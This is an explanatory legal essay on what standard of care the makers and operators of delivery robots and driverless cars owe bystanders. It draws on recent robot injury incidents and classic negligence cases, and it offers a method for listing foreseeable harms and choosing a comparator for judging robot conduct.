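# What standard of care should embodied AI agents owe bystanders

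## Negligence, bystanders and robots: the background

Embodied AI agents, or robots for short, are AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a body, such as delivery robots, humanoids and driverless cars. Many now move among bystanders, who are people exposed to a robot's risks but who don't own, operate, hire or ride in it. The standard of care is the legal measure of how careful someone must be toward such people. Courts have spent more than a century working it out for human drivers and the makers of ordinary goods. They have far fewer decisions to go on for robots, and it is not always clear whose care they should examine when nobody was steering.

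On the morning of 22 September 2023, Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, was standing near the gates of a campus garage when a six-wheeled food delivery robot came along the sidewalk. She waited for it to pass and then walked behind it. The robot reversed and knocked her down. Van Buhler (2023), the campus police officer who answered the call, found her on the ground with lower back pain and a fresh cut about four inches long on her arm. Camera footage showed that the robot had already backed up once, when a car tried to enter the garage. In the footage of the collision, Van Buhler could see no car or anything else in front of the robot. The robot then rolled forward a few feet and reversed toward Perez again while she lay there, but the analyst who reviewed the video wrote that it stopped without hitting her again.

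Perez has sued Starship Technologies, the company behind the robot. According to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), she says doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture, and her lawyers claim lifelong impairment. These are allegations so far. A person who stepped backward without looking and knocked over an elderly woman would have little defence. Judging the robot's collision means examining the reversing manoeuvre, the software that produced it, the attention of whoever was monitoring, and the decision to send out the 19 robots that a Starship employee told Van Buhler were running that day.

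### Where robots meet the public

Sidewalk delivery robots have become ordinary in parts of several cities. Chicago's City Council approved a pilot programme in 2022. Coco Robotics began in two wards in late 2024, and Serve Robotics later launched 50 machines across much of the North and West Sides, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. By October 2026 the robots were a constant in some neighbourhoods, as The Star's *Two class-action lawsuits filed against food delivery robot companies* (2026) put it. Starship's machines also carry Uber Eats orders in Sheffield, England. Driverless taxis, which are much heavier and faster, carry passengers in several American cities.

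In one minor incident, several Coco robots rerouted at the same moment while leaving their station and crowded a Chicago sidewalk. The company blamed a deployment error, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Other incidents are more serious. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone. In Jersey City, a cyclist is suing after a crash with a robot made by Avride. News 12 New York carried a suggestion that this may be the first reported case of a delivery robot seriously injuring someone, but that cannot be right if Perez proves her fracture.

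Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reported that a robot's collision with a bus injured nine people in Tallinn, Estonia. According to The Machine Record's incident log, *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, a Starship robot entered a crossing against a red light on the evening of 26 October 2026. The bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. The city's transport company put the number of injured at up to nine.

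### What is distinctive about a bystander

The Tallinn passengers were bystanders even though the robot never touched them, and Perez was a bystander even though she worked on the campus the robot served. None of them had any dealings with Starship over the robot involved, which distinguishes them from the customer who ordered the food or the buyer of a car.

A customer has a contract, which can set out who bears which risks. A buyer receives a manual with warnings and can decide that the product is not worth having. Both get something in return for the danger, such as a meal or a journey. A bystander has no contract to rely on, has read no warning, gains nothing from the particular trip that endangers her, and can take few precautions. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) makes a related point about control by contrasting a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a patient whom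 a hospital exposes to AI without the patient's knowledge.

This can be overstated. People on a sidewalk can look where they are going, and American and English courts commonly reduce a claimant's damages if she was also careless. A neighbourhood may also gain from cheap deliveries or from cars that crash less. But Perez had waited for the machine to go by, and it is hard to say what more she should have done. If bystanders can do little, most of the useful precautions can be taken only by the maker, who designs or builds the robot or its software, and the operator, who runs it.

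### What an injured bystander has to prove

Negligence is the branch of law that makes people pay for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Lawyers usually divide a claim into four elements, and the claimant must show that each is more likely than not.

- **Duty:** the defendant had a legal obligation to take care toward people like the claimant.
- **Breach:** the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care.
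- **Causation:** the breach brought about the injury, and the connection was not too remote.
- **Damage:** the claimant suffered a kind of harm that the law recognises, most plainly bodily injury or damage to property.

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that American courts now define duty so broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, that defendants seldom contest it. The requirement of damage is a firmer limit on liability. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but nobody can sue him in negligence. A delivery company that sends out badly tested robots but causes no damage is in the same position.

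The video of Perez's fall shows that the robot knocked her down, but to prove causation in a negligence claim, she must also connect her injury to somebody's carelessness. Suppose, hypothetically, that Starship had skipped a test of the robot's rear sensors. Perez would need to show that the test would probably have exposed the fault and that a repair would have prevented the fall. Choi expects developers to answer such claims by arguing that further safety measures would have made no difference.

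He is less persuaded by the argument that the AI system is an independent actor that breaks the chain of causation between developer and victim. In his view, a developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible if the general nature of the harm was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the system's exact behaviour. Foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm, is relevant to duty and breach as well as causation.

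Courts use the standard of care to decide whether a defendant breached a duty. They usually ask what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the circumstances. The test is objective, so a defendant's best effort is no defence if a reasonable person would have done better. As Choi illustrates, courts hold professional racing drivers and newly licensed teenagers to the same standard when they drive on the road. By the same reasoning, an unpaid hobbyist who builds an AI model would have to know what the reasonably prudent modeller knows, but would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that few people yet use in practice.

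The test is also based on how people should behave, which can be stricter than how they usually behave. Its weakness is that it depends on some agreement about good practice. Choi points out that software developers have argued for years about what counts as reasonable development without settling the question, and software largely determines how a robot behaves on a sidewalk.

Negligence is one of three routes to compensation. The second, strict liability, is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. In its pure form, which courts reserve for a few activities such as blasting or keeping wild animals, Perez would need to show only that the robot hurt her. The third, product liability, falls between the two. The claimant must prove that the product was defective but, at least in theory, not that anyone was careless in making it. The defect may be in one badly built unit or in the design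 itself. A design is defective if it makes the product unreasonably dangerous, and to decide what is unreasonable, a court often asks much the same questions as in negligence. Choi says that notions of reasonableness now govern most of product liability.

Perez has pleaded negligence and strict product liability. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reports her claim that the robot's self-driving software and sensors were defective and unreasonably dangerous. She is also suing an unnamed remote operator, who she says either failed to intervene or steered the robot backward into her. If the operator steered it, the self-driving software may not have contributed to the accident.

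### How the law came to protect strangers

Someone run down by a careless driver could sue the driver long before there were motor cars. Suing the vehicle's maker was much harder, because nineteenth-century courts generally held that a manufacturer owed a duty of care only to the person who had bought from him. Lawyers call this the privity rule and usually trace it to *Winterbottom v Wright*, an English case of 1842 about a mail coach that broke down.

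In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (Cardozo, 1916), the New York Court of Appeals largely ended the rule that a negligent manufacturer was liable only to the party it had sold to. MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer and was thrown out and hurt when a wheel made of bad wood collapsed. Under the old rule, Buick owed him nothing because it had sold the car to the dealer. Cardozo thought this absurd, since the dealer was the one person who was almost certain not to drive the car. He held that a manufacturer must make a product carefully, whatever the contracts say, if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when negligently made and the manufacturer knows that people other than the purchaser will use it without new tests. He wrote that the court had put the source of this obligation "in the law."

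Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable supplier, which had delivered 80,000 others, none of which had proved to have defective wood. Cardozo still held Buick responsible for the finished car and for running ordinary, simple tests on its parts. He left open whether the supplier of a part would be liable too. A robot maker that buys its cameras or vision software from a supplier would have trouble arguing that it isn't likewise responsible for the finished robot.

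*One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026), a law review article on *MacPherson v. Buick*, quotes a leading textbook's judgment that Cardozo "substantially abolished the privity rule for negligence cases". But MacPherson had bought the car, though from a dealer rather than from Buick, and Cardozo wrote about people who use the product. A pedestrian hit by the car would have had to argue for extending the ruling to bystanders.

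British law took a wider view sixteen years later. In *M'Alister or Donoghue (Pauper) v Stevenson* (Buckmaster, Tomlin et al., 1932), the House of Lords heard the appeal of a woman who said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle containing a decomposed snail. A friend had bought the bottle, so she had no contract with anyone. Lord Atkin framed the issue as whether a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the ultimate consumer when nobody in between can inspect the product. The Lords decided three to two that it does.

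Atkin rested his answer on a broader principle. A person must take reasonable care to avoid acts and omissions that could foreseeably injure his neighbours, meaning those so closely and directly affected by what he does that he ought to have them in mind. A neighbour need not have bought or used the product, so a woman on the sidewalk where a company runs its robots easily qualifies. Lord Buckmaster, dissenting, relied on an older judge's warning that if the courts went one step beyond the parties to the contract, there was no reason not to go fifty. Much of the later law on duty and foreseeability is an attempt to limit who is owed a duty.

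The clearest statement about bystanders comes from a California product liability case, *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (Peters, 1969). On the plaintiffs' evidence, the drive shaft of a nearly new Rambler station wagon came loose, and the car swerved across the road into a vehicle belonging to Anna May Waters. She had never had anything to do with American Motors. As recently as 1965, the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, had left open whether strict liability for defective products protected bystanders like her.

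Peters held for the California Supreme Court that strict liability extended to bystanders. It did not rest on contract, so the claim could not be defeated by the lack of a contract or of any promise from the maker to bystanders. He added that bystanders should, "if anything", have more protection than buyers, because a buyer can inspect the car and choose a reputable maker and dealer, while a bystander ordinarily can do neither.

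*Elmore* gives bystanders a strong position in principle, but they must still prove a defect, and the plaintiffs in that case had to show that the defect existed at the time of sale. That requirement suits a drive shaft better than a delivery robot, whose operator may never sell it and may change its software every few weeks. Choi mentions lingering doubts about whether AI counts as a "product" when teams of people continually manage it behind the scenes.

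### The machine's behaviour and the people's conduct

A robot cannot literally owe anyone care, because it is not a legal person. Nobody can sue it, and it has no money to pay damages. Some scholars have proposed legal personhood for AI systems, as Herbosch notes, but neither American nor British law has adopted the idea. Saying that the robot should have looked behind it, or that it owed Perez more care, is therefore shorthand for duties that fall on makers, operators and sometimes owners.

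Arizona's statutes show how easily the shorthand gets into legal drafting. An earlier law, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 28-913 Personal delivery devices; operation; insurance* (2019), gave the delivery device itself the "rights and duties" of a pedestrian. Arizona repealed it in 2020. The later text, in FindLaw's *Arizona Revised Statutes Title 28. Transportation § 28-1223. Operator*, names the business as the operator, but only for assessing compliance with traffic laws. It also requires a human agent who "is capable of monitoring or exercising physical control", which is looser than the active monitoring described in press accounts of the Perez suit. A neighbouring section, the Arizona Legislature's *28-1224. Operation requirements*, still places requirements on the device, which must yield to pedestrians and be "monitored or controlled" so that it does not unreasonably interfere with them.

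The shorthand covers both whether the machine's behaviour was careful, judged as if a person had done the same thing, and whether the people who designed, tested and deployed it were careful. The answers can differ, because a robot can make a bad mistake even if the company was careful, or behave well all year despite the company's recklessness. In Tallinn the robot crossed on red, which would be careless in a pedestrian. Starship attributed the error to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals for pedestrians and vehicles. Whether its staff were careless depends on other facts, such as how often the robots had previously misread signals at night and what the company did about it.

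Negligence law focuses on people rather than technology. Choi favours it because he thinks a focus on the technology lets engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. The machine's behaviour still matters as evidence, and in a product liability claim it is almost the main issue.

### Three uses of a standard of care

A court uses the standard to judge an injury that has already happened. It examines one event, often with video, and knows the outcome. It can hear witnesses and decide what reasonable care required in those circumstances.

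An engineer has to specify a design before anything has gone wrong, and a robot cannot execute the instruction "be reasonable." Somebody must choose how fast the robot may reverse, how much clear space it needs behind it, and what it does when a sensor gives a doubtful reading. Sometimes companies add a rule after an accident. After its robots crashed into bus shelters in Chicago, Serve Robotics changed the software to make them slow down near shelters, the company's Kashani said in the GRASP Lab article.

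Regulators and city councils decide whether a machine may be deployed. They judge a fleet over many thousands of trips, and they may reasonably accept some injuries if the alternative is worse. Their approval would not settle Perez's claim. A robot with an excellent overall record can still have reversed into her because of a fault its maker should have found, and a jury could hold the maker liable for that without concluding that the fleet should be withdrawn.

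## Deciding which harms should have been foreseen

A company is not careless for failing to guard against a danger no reasonable person would have anticipated. Perez's lawyers can argue that a machine that reverses along a campus sidewalk will sooner or later hit someone behind it. Starship could reply that no engineer would have predicted the exact sequence of sensor readings and software decisions that sent this robot backward when it did. Both may well be true, so a court has to decide how generally to describe the harm before it can ask whether anyone should have foreseen it.

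### Duty, breach and proximate cause

American state courts consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and proximate cause, the rule that excludes liability for consequences too remote from the carelessness. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes how the test for foreseeability differs across the three.

To decide duty, a judge asks whether the defendant should have had people like the claimant in mind. To decide breach, a jury asks how likely and how serious an injury would have looked beforehand to a reasonable person in the defendant's position, and what precautions were available. The exact injury doesn't matter to breach. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Both were equally negligent because they exposed other people to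 the same range of dangers. To decide proximate cause, the jury asks whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk.

In England a judge normally decides all of this. In America a judge who finds the harm unforeseeable at the duty stage can end the case before a jury hears it. New York judges look closely at the facts of each case before they recognise a duty, while Arizona and Wisconsin have taken foreseeability out of the duty stage. If Arizona law governs Perez's claim, Starship would have to put any argument about unforeseeable software to a jury.

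### How generally to describe the harm

Perez's fall can be described as "a robot strikes a pedestrian" or "a reversing robot knocks down someone standing behind it." It can also be described in full engineering detail. In a hypothetical account, a camera mistook a reflection for an obstacle ahead, and the route planner, using a map that was eleven seconds old, treated the space behind the robot as empty. Anyone could have predicted a collision in general terms, but probably nobody could have predicted that sequence of errors.

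The most famous American case on foreseeable harm is *Palsgraf v. Long Island R. R. Co.* (Cardozo, 1928). Two railway guards were helping a man onto a moving train when they dislodged his package, which was about fifteen inches long and wrapped in newspaper. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and the shock knocked over scales many feet away that hit Helen Palsgraf. Cardozo held that the railway had not been negligent toward her, since the guards had no sign that the package could endanger a person standing so far off. He wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed." Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that courts should deal with far-fetched consequences under proximate cause.

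*Palsgraf* helps robot makers less than it appears to, because Cardozo wrote that a defendant need not have had notice of the particular way an accident would occur if the possibility of an accident was clear to an ordinarily prudent person. The guards had no reason to think they were endangering Palsgraf, whereas the maker of a heavy machine that drives itself among pedestrians knows that it may run into them. A closer parallel would be a robot that nudges a parked bicycle whose saddlebag happens to be full of fireworks.

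British law took its main test from *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), an Australian appeal to the Privy Council known as *The Wagon Mound* after the ship. The ship's engineers had carelessly let furnace oil overflow into the water. Much of it drifted to a wharf, where it later caught fire and did extensive damage. The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. The claimants had argued at trial that furnace oil could not have caught fire, so the spill must have been petrol.

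The oil had also done some minor damage by congealing on the slipways. Under an English decision of 1921, a defendant whose carelessness caused some foreseeable damage had to pay for all the direct results, however surprising. The Privy Council rejected that rule and held that a defendant is liable only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen, judged without hindsight. Viscount Simonds wrote, "After the event even a fool is wise." In a second appeal over the same fire, *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, the Privy Council relied on different evidence and held the defendant liable.

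The House of Lords' decision in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) showed how broadly courts can define the "kind" of harm that must be foreseeable. Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for tea, leaving an open manhole under a tent with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, were playing with a lamp when it fell down the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the younger boy was severely burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. The Scottish courts rejected the claim, and one judge reasoned that an explosion differed in kind from anything foreseeable. On appeal, Lord Jenkins found the distinction between burning and exploding too fine, and Lord Reid said it was no defence that a known source of danger had behaved unpredictably.

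For robots, *Hughes* may be the most useful of these decisions. The kind of harm Perez suffered was a fall after a collision. The software fault, if there was one, is the manner in which it happened, and a fractured spine instead of a bruise is a matter of extent. On Lord Reid's reasoning, neither a surprising manner nor a surprising extent would excuse the company. The kind of harm could still be disputed if, for example, a robot's radio interfered with a passer-by's pacemaker.

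A claimant can also describe the harm too broadly. Almost any machine could foreseeably hurt someone, but describing the harm that way does not suggest any precaution, so it does little to prove breach. A more specific description, such as "a reversing robot may knock down someone behind it", suggests precautions such as rear sensors and a low reversing speed.

### People a maker should expect

The leading British case on vulnerable pedestrians is the House of Lords' *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964). According to Casemine's summary, *Haley v. London Electricity Board*, workers had dug a trench in a pavement and laid a long-handled tool across the path as a guard. The handle sloped from a few inches above the ground at the kerb to about two feet at the railings. Sighted people could see it, but Haley, who was blind and walked alone to his bus, missed it with his cane, fell and lost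 his hearing.

The board argued that it owed a duty only to able-bodied pedestrians, and that a wider duty would require precautions for every conceivable infirmity. The Lords unanimously disagreed. Statistics and everyday experience showed that blind people often walk along city pavements, and a light fence two feet high, like those the Post Office already used, would have been enough. The Lords limited the duty by distinguishing blindness from rare susceptibilities that nobody would have reason to expect.

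A stationary delivery robot can endanger pedestrians in much the same way as the board's tool handle. People who can see it and step sideways will walk round it, but a blind pedestrian may not find it in time, and a wheelchair user may have no way round. If the robot stops at the top of a kerb ramp, it can trap a wheelchair user in the road with traffic coming. Engineers can easily leave stopping off a list of dangers because it looks like the safe response to doubt. Wheelchair users are as foreseeable on a sidewalk as Haley was, and a maker that tested its robot only around people who were standing up would struggle to argue otherwise.

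Lord Morris said in *Hughes* that children may meddle with objects that have no special attraction for anyone else, and that expecting people to allow for this is not too exacting. American judges had long applied similar reasoning to children who played on railway turntables. A small robot with lights and a lid is probably more tempting than the paraffin lamp in *Hughes*, and some children will block it, climb on it or put their fingers near its wheels.

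Adults react to robots as well. A robot that comes up silently behind someone may startle her into stepping off the kerb. Someone who feels crowded may push or kick the robot, which may then topple onto a third person or, if it is a humanoid, throw out an arm to recover its balance. The company would naturally argue that the human reaction caused the injury.

English judges dealt with that kind of argument in *Scott v Shepherd* (1773). Shepherd threw a lit firework into a market, two people in turn threw it on to protect themselves or the goods on the stalls, and it burst in Scott's face. Scott sued Shepherd and won. Abungu finds an early form of foreseeability in Blackstone's dissent, which suggested that another person's act need not break the chain of causation if the injury was a predictable result of the original wrong. In *Hughes*, Lord Morris relied on a 1955 case about a nursery school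 that let a four-year-old wander into the road. It was foreseeable that a driver might come to harm avoiding the child. The Tallinn bus passengers, who fell when their driver braked for a robot, were in a similar position.

Lord Reid accepted that a new and unexpected factor, such as a falling ceiling, could be the real cause of an accident. A flinch or a protective shove is not that kind of factor. A deliberate kick is harder to classify. If someone kicks the robot and hurts his own foot, a court may well put most or all of the blame on him. But if the robot then falls on a child, the child has done nothing wrong, and a company that runs robots on public streets can hardly say it never expected anyone to kick one.

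### The defence that a learned system is unpredictable

In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020), Rachum-Twaig argued that the actions of AI-based robots are almost inherently unforeseeable. With machine learning, designers set a goal and the program finds its own way to reach it through repeated trials, so the designers may not know how it succeeded. He expects behaviour to become less predictable as goals become vaguer and surroundings more complicated, and a city sidewalk is very complicated. Abungu summarises a similar argument by Yavar Bathaee, who asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if the people who built it cannot.

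The argument has some force, but a harm can be foreseeable even when the robot's specific action is not. The Post Office workers could not have predicted what their lamp would do either. A maker may not know when its robot will misjudge a gap, but it can still know that the robot sometimes will and that a person may be standing there.

The defence is stronger for some kinds of AI than for others. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) is mainly about tools that advise people. A doctor who receives a recommendation based on patterns no human can follow may be unable to tell whether it is good, so it is hard to say what reasonable care would require of her. Driverless cars are different because they copy something people already do. If the car hits something, anyone watching can tell that it made an error. For the same reason, a tester who doesn't understand a sidewalk robot's neural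 network can still write down in advance what the robot must not do.

### Abungu's reply

Abungu accepts that modern AI is opaque but argues that it doesn't have to be. Developers choose large neural networks over decision trees or rule-based programs because the networks are more accurate and can do more. They also choose to specify a reward and let the system find its own strategy. He calls these decisions about what to leave out of a system's specification "abstraction choices". In his view, a developer who gives up predictability for performance should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defence. Developers also can't defend the choice simply by showing that most of the industry has made it, since courts have held that common practice can fall short of reasonable care.

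He would change the law only at the duty stage. Judges would treat any personal injury resulting from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent as foreseeable by its developer, except in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious national security concern. The claimant would not have to trace her injury to a particular design choice. Juries would still weigh the facts on breach and proximate cause, as they do now.

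His argument about choice is weaker for robots than for some other systems. No simple decision tree can recognize a wheelchair in a camera image nearly as well as a neural network, so a maker who chose the tree would probably build a more dangerous robot. Selbst also doubts that interpretable systems can expose every error. He describes a medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because they got treatment sooner. Doctors could question that result because they understood how asthma and pneumonia are related, but they would have had no way to judge a strange correlation with skin cancer.

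But makers also decide how heavy the robot is, whether it goes onto a crowded sidewalk, and whether a simple mechanism such as a bumper switch can stop it when the network is wrong. Those decisions support Abungu's conclusion better than the choice of a neural network does.

Other scholars propose different changes. Abungu reports that Gabriel Weil wants courts to interpret foreseeability broadly when deciding proximate cause, and to hold developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk. Herbosch likewise asks whether a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. He thinks tort law, which includes negligence, needs only targeted refinements. Selbst is more pessimistic. He expects people injured through AI decision aids to regularly lose their cases, and thinks negligence law may not adapt unless legislation at least requires interpretable and transparent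 systems. Rachum-Twaig doubts that courts can set the right level of care. He would presume negligence unless the people responsible had met fixed duties, such as monitoring the robot, fitting an emergency brake and keeping its software patched. If they had, the injured person would have to prove negligence in the usual way.

Abungu and Weil disagree about where a claim is most likely to fail. Abungu worries that judges will dismiss cases early, and he finds that juries give both sides a fair chance at the later stages. He bases this finding mostly on the wording of the legal tests, not on a study of verdicts. He also acknowledges that a claim can fail at proximate cause if the harm came through an unexpected chain of events, and developers will argue that their software caused harm in this way. Weil's proposal would matter more in a state such as Arizona, where a lack of foreseeability no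 longer defeats a claim at the duty stage.

### Whether the reply amounts to strict liability

Suppose two companies each have a robot that runs similar learned software and reverses into a pedestrian. One company ran 2,000 reversing trials with adults, children and wheelchair users behind the robot and fixed the failures it found, while the other ran none. Under Abungu's proposal, both owe a duty of care. The company that tested has a good chance of defeating the claim that it breached that duty, while the other will probably lose if trials would have exposed the fault. Under strict liability, both would have to pay whether or not they had tested.

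So the claimant would still have to prove carelessness. The proposal could come close to strict liability if courts treated the use of an opaque model as careless in itself, since nearly every maker of a modern robot would then be in breach from the first day. Selbst similarly warns that, when it was reasonable to adopt an AI tool, blaming the user for an error no human could have detected turns negligence into strict liability. A restaurant that buys a finished delivery robot might fairly make that argument, but the robot's maker would have more trouble making it.

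In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan would add to negligence law a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability. The product liability doctrine sometimes lets a claimant rely on the malfunction itself without identifying the precise defect.

Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating have a more basic objection to removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that nobody takes extra precautions against what they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter to breach and proximate cause, and that developers might take general precautions, such as making models more transparent. The objection has little force for sidewalk robots anyway, because collisions with pedestrians are easy to foresee.

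### What an incident report changes

Courts judge breach by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, so a report of an earlier incident can change the outcome. A ship's engineer who had read about the wharf fire could no longer say that furnace oil on water seemed safe. After the Tallinn crash, Starship would find it hard to argue that another misread signal beside an illuminated advertisement was unforeseeable, even if the event is described that narrowly. A near miss can provide the same knowledge without the injury. According to Selbst, if people catalogue the cases that AI systems get wrong, errors that once seemed mysterious may form patterns, and the lessons may become part of reasonable care.

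A report of a fault does not by itself prove that the company breached its duty. The company needs time to read the report and repair the fault, and the risk may be too small to require a precaution, as the House of Lords held in 1951 about cricket balls hit out of a ground. A competitor may have had no access to the report.

A clean safety record is weak evidence that a harm was unforeseeable. In *Miller v South of Scotland Electricity Board* (1958), the House of Lords recognised that nobody can predict all the ways in which dangers may arise, and held that an employer can be liable without having foreseen the precise accident. A company also can't protect itself by keeping no logs, because the test includes what it should have known.

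### Listing the harms for one robot in one place

A maker or operator can use these decisions to list the foreseeable harms before deploying the robot. This list comes before any judgement about which precautions are worth taking.

1. Write down the robot's weight, speed, stopping distance and cargo, along with its exact route and hours. The same robot needs a different list outside a school in the afternoon than at midnight.
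2. Watch the place at several times of day and note who is there, including people at work and people in vehicles. Add groups that are common in any city, such as blind pedestrians, even if none came past.
3. List everything the robot does, including waiting, reversing, tipping over and losing its connection.
4. For each action and each group, write how a person could get hurt, either by the robot or through her own reaction to it. Leave the software out. Assume that the robot may make any movement it is physically capable of at the wrong moment, for no known reason.
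5. Add incidents, near misses, complaints and interventions by remote operators, from other companies too where they are available.
6. Check that each entry points to at least one possible precaution. If it points to none, the description is too broad. If it points only to the repair of a single bug, it is too narrow.
7. Revise the list when the software, route or season changes, and keep dated copies.

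For a delivery robot near a campus garage, some entries might look like this. They are invented.

| What the robot does | Who is exposed | Possible harm | A precaution to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses away from a gate | An attendant behind it | She falls and breaks a bone | Rear sensors and a low reversing speed |
| Stops on a kerb ramp | A wheelchair user crossing the road | A car hits her while she waits | No stopping on ramps |
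| Waits across the pavement | A blind pedestrian | He trips over it | A sound, and a body that a cane will find |
| Tips over after a kick | A child beside it | It lands on her | A wider base and a motor cut-off |
| Enters the road on red | Standing bus passengers | They fall when the driver brakes | A stop at the kerb when the signal is unclear |

A list of foreseeable harms is probably too narrow if it covers only injuries to alert adults, or only injuries from contact with a moving robot. Other warning signs are that most entries begin with a named technical fault, that two very different sites have the same list, or that nobody outside the engineering team contributed to it. The clearest sign is a reported incident that doesn't fit any entry.

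## Choosing whom the robot is compared with

Even when a harm is foreseeable, a court needs a standard for how well the robot should have dealt with it. If a child runs into the road from behind a stopped car, for example, the court needs some idea of what careful driving would have achieved before it can call the robot's driving careless. The comparator is the real or imagined actor whose conduct or record sets that standard. Courts compare a human defendant with the reasonable person. Scholars and legislators have proposed comparing robots with an attentive human, with the combined record of people and machines, or with other machines.

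A court can ask what the comparator would have done in the moments before one injury, or how many injuries it would have caused over the same distance. This choice also matters, because a robot can pass either test and fail the other.

### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, published preliminary findings in March. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the taxi had just let out a passenger in front of the school and turned into a street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road through the gap in front of it. The taxi was travelling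 at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the curb with minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

Waymo said that the car braked hard as soon as it detected the girl and had slowed to under 6 mph when it touched her. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), a fully attentive human driver in the company's computer model hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, told Axios that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand or taken another route. His point concerns how the car should have been driving before the girl came into view, which Waymo's comparison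 doesn't cover.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, is examining Koopman's point. Five days after the collision, it opened an investigation into whether the car used "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time (NHTSA, 2026). It noted a crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have reached a conclusion yet. The NTSB's preliminary findings don't include an impact speed, so the 6 mph figure is still Waymo's own.

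### An attentive and careful human

William Widen, a law professor, and Koopman want the law to treat an automated driving system as if it were a driver. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposed a new legal category, the "computer driver". An injured person could claim that the computer driver was negligent, and the manufacturer would be liable. The usual rules on shared fault would still apply, and American states could keep regulating drivers while the federal government regulates equipment. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) turned the proposal into a draft statute, which also has rules for handing control to a human. The computer driver would be negligent if it took less care than an attentive and unimpaired human would in similar circumstances.

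Comparing the robot with a reasonable human driver gives a bystander the same protection whether a person or a computer is driving, and jurors already know roughly what careful driving looks like. It is also stricter than a comparison with the average driver. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) notes that the average person may sometimes text while driving, but the reasonable person would not. It adds that the type of mistake matters as well as the number.

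Some robot mistakes are easy to judge by comparing the robot with a human. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a driverless taxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over with the person underneath. An attentive human who had just hit someone would have found out where the person was before moving again.

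British law makes a similar comparison. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a standard borrowed from the criminal law on careless driving. They must also aim for safer roads overall than Britain would have without the vehicles. The government collected evidence on the principles in the summer of 2025. At that time, it planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

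The main objection is that a human comparator may be too lenient. A robot can look in every direction at once and doesn't get tired. If it detects a danger that no person could have seen and does nothing, it still meets the human standard. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, deals with this by asking whether the vehicle could reasonably have avoided the crash. If an automated car detects another driver running a red light and has time to stop, it should stop, even though the other driver would be blamed for a crash.

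A single human driver is also a poor comparison for failures that affect a whole fleet. Koopman and Widen mention many mass strandings of driverless cars, including one attributed to an overloaded phone network during a concert. No individual driver could cause that, so a court would have to look at how the company planned for a lost connection.

### The combined record of people and machines

Diamantis (2025) argues in *Reasonable AI* that comparing AI with reasonable people sets too low a standard, because AI can and should do better at many tasks. But often too few comparable AI systems exist to provide a separate baseline. He would therefore compare a system's injury rate with the combined rate for everyone doing the activity, human and AI, and count the system as negligent if its rate is higher.

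Suppose, using invented figures, that human drivers cause 1.0 injury per million kilometres and AI drivers cause 0.5. The bar is the average of the two rates, weighted by each group's share of the total distance driven.

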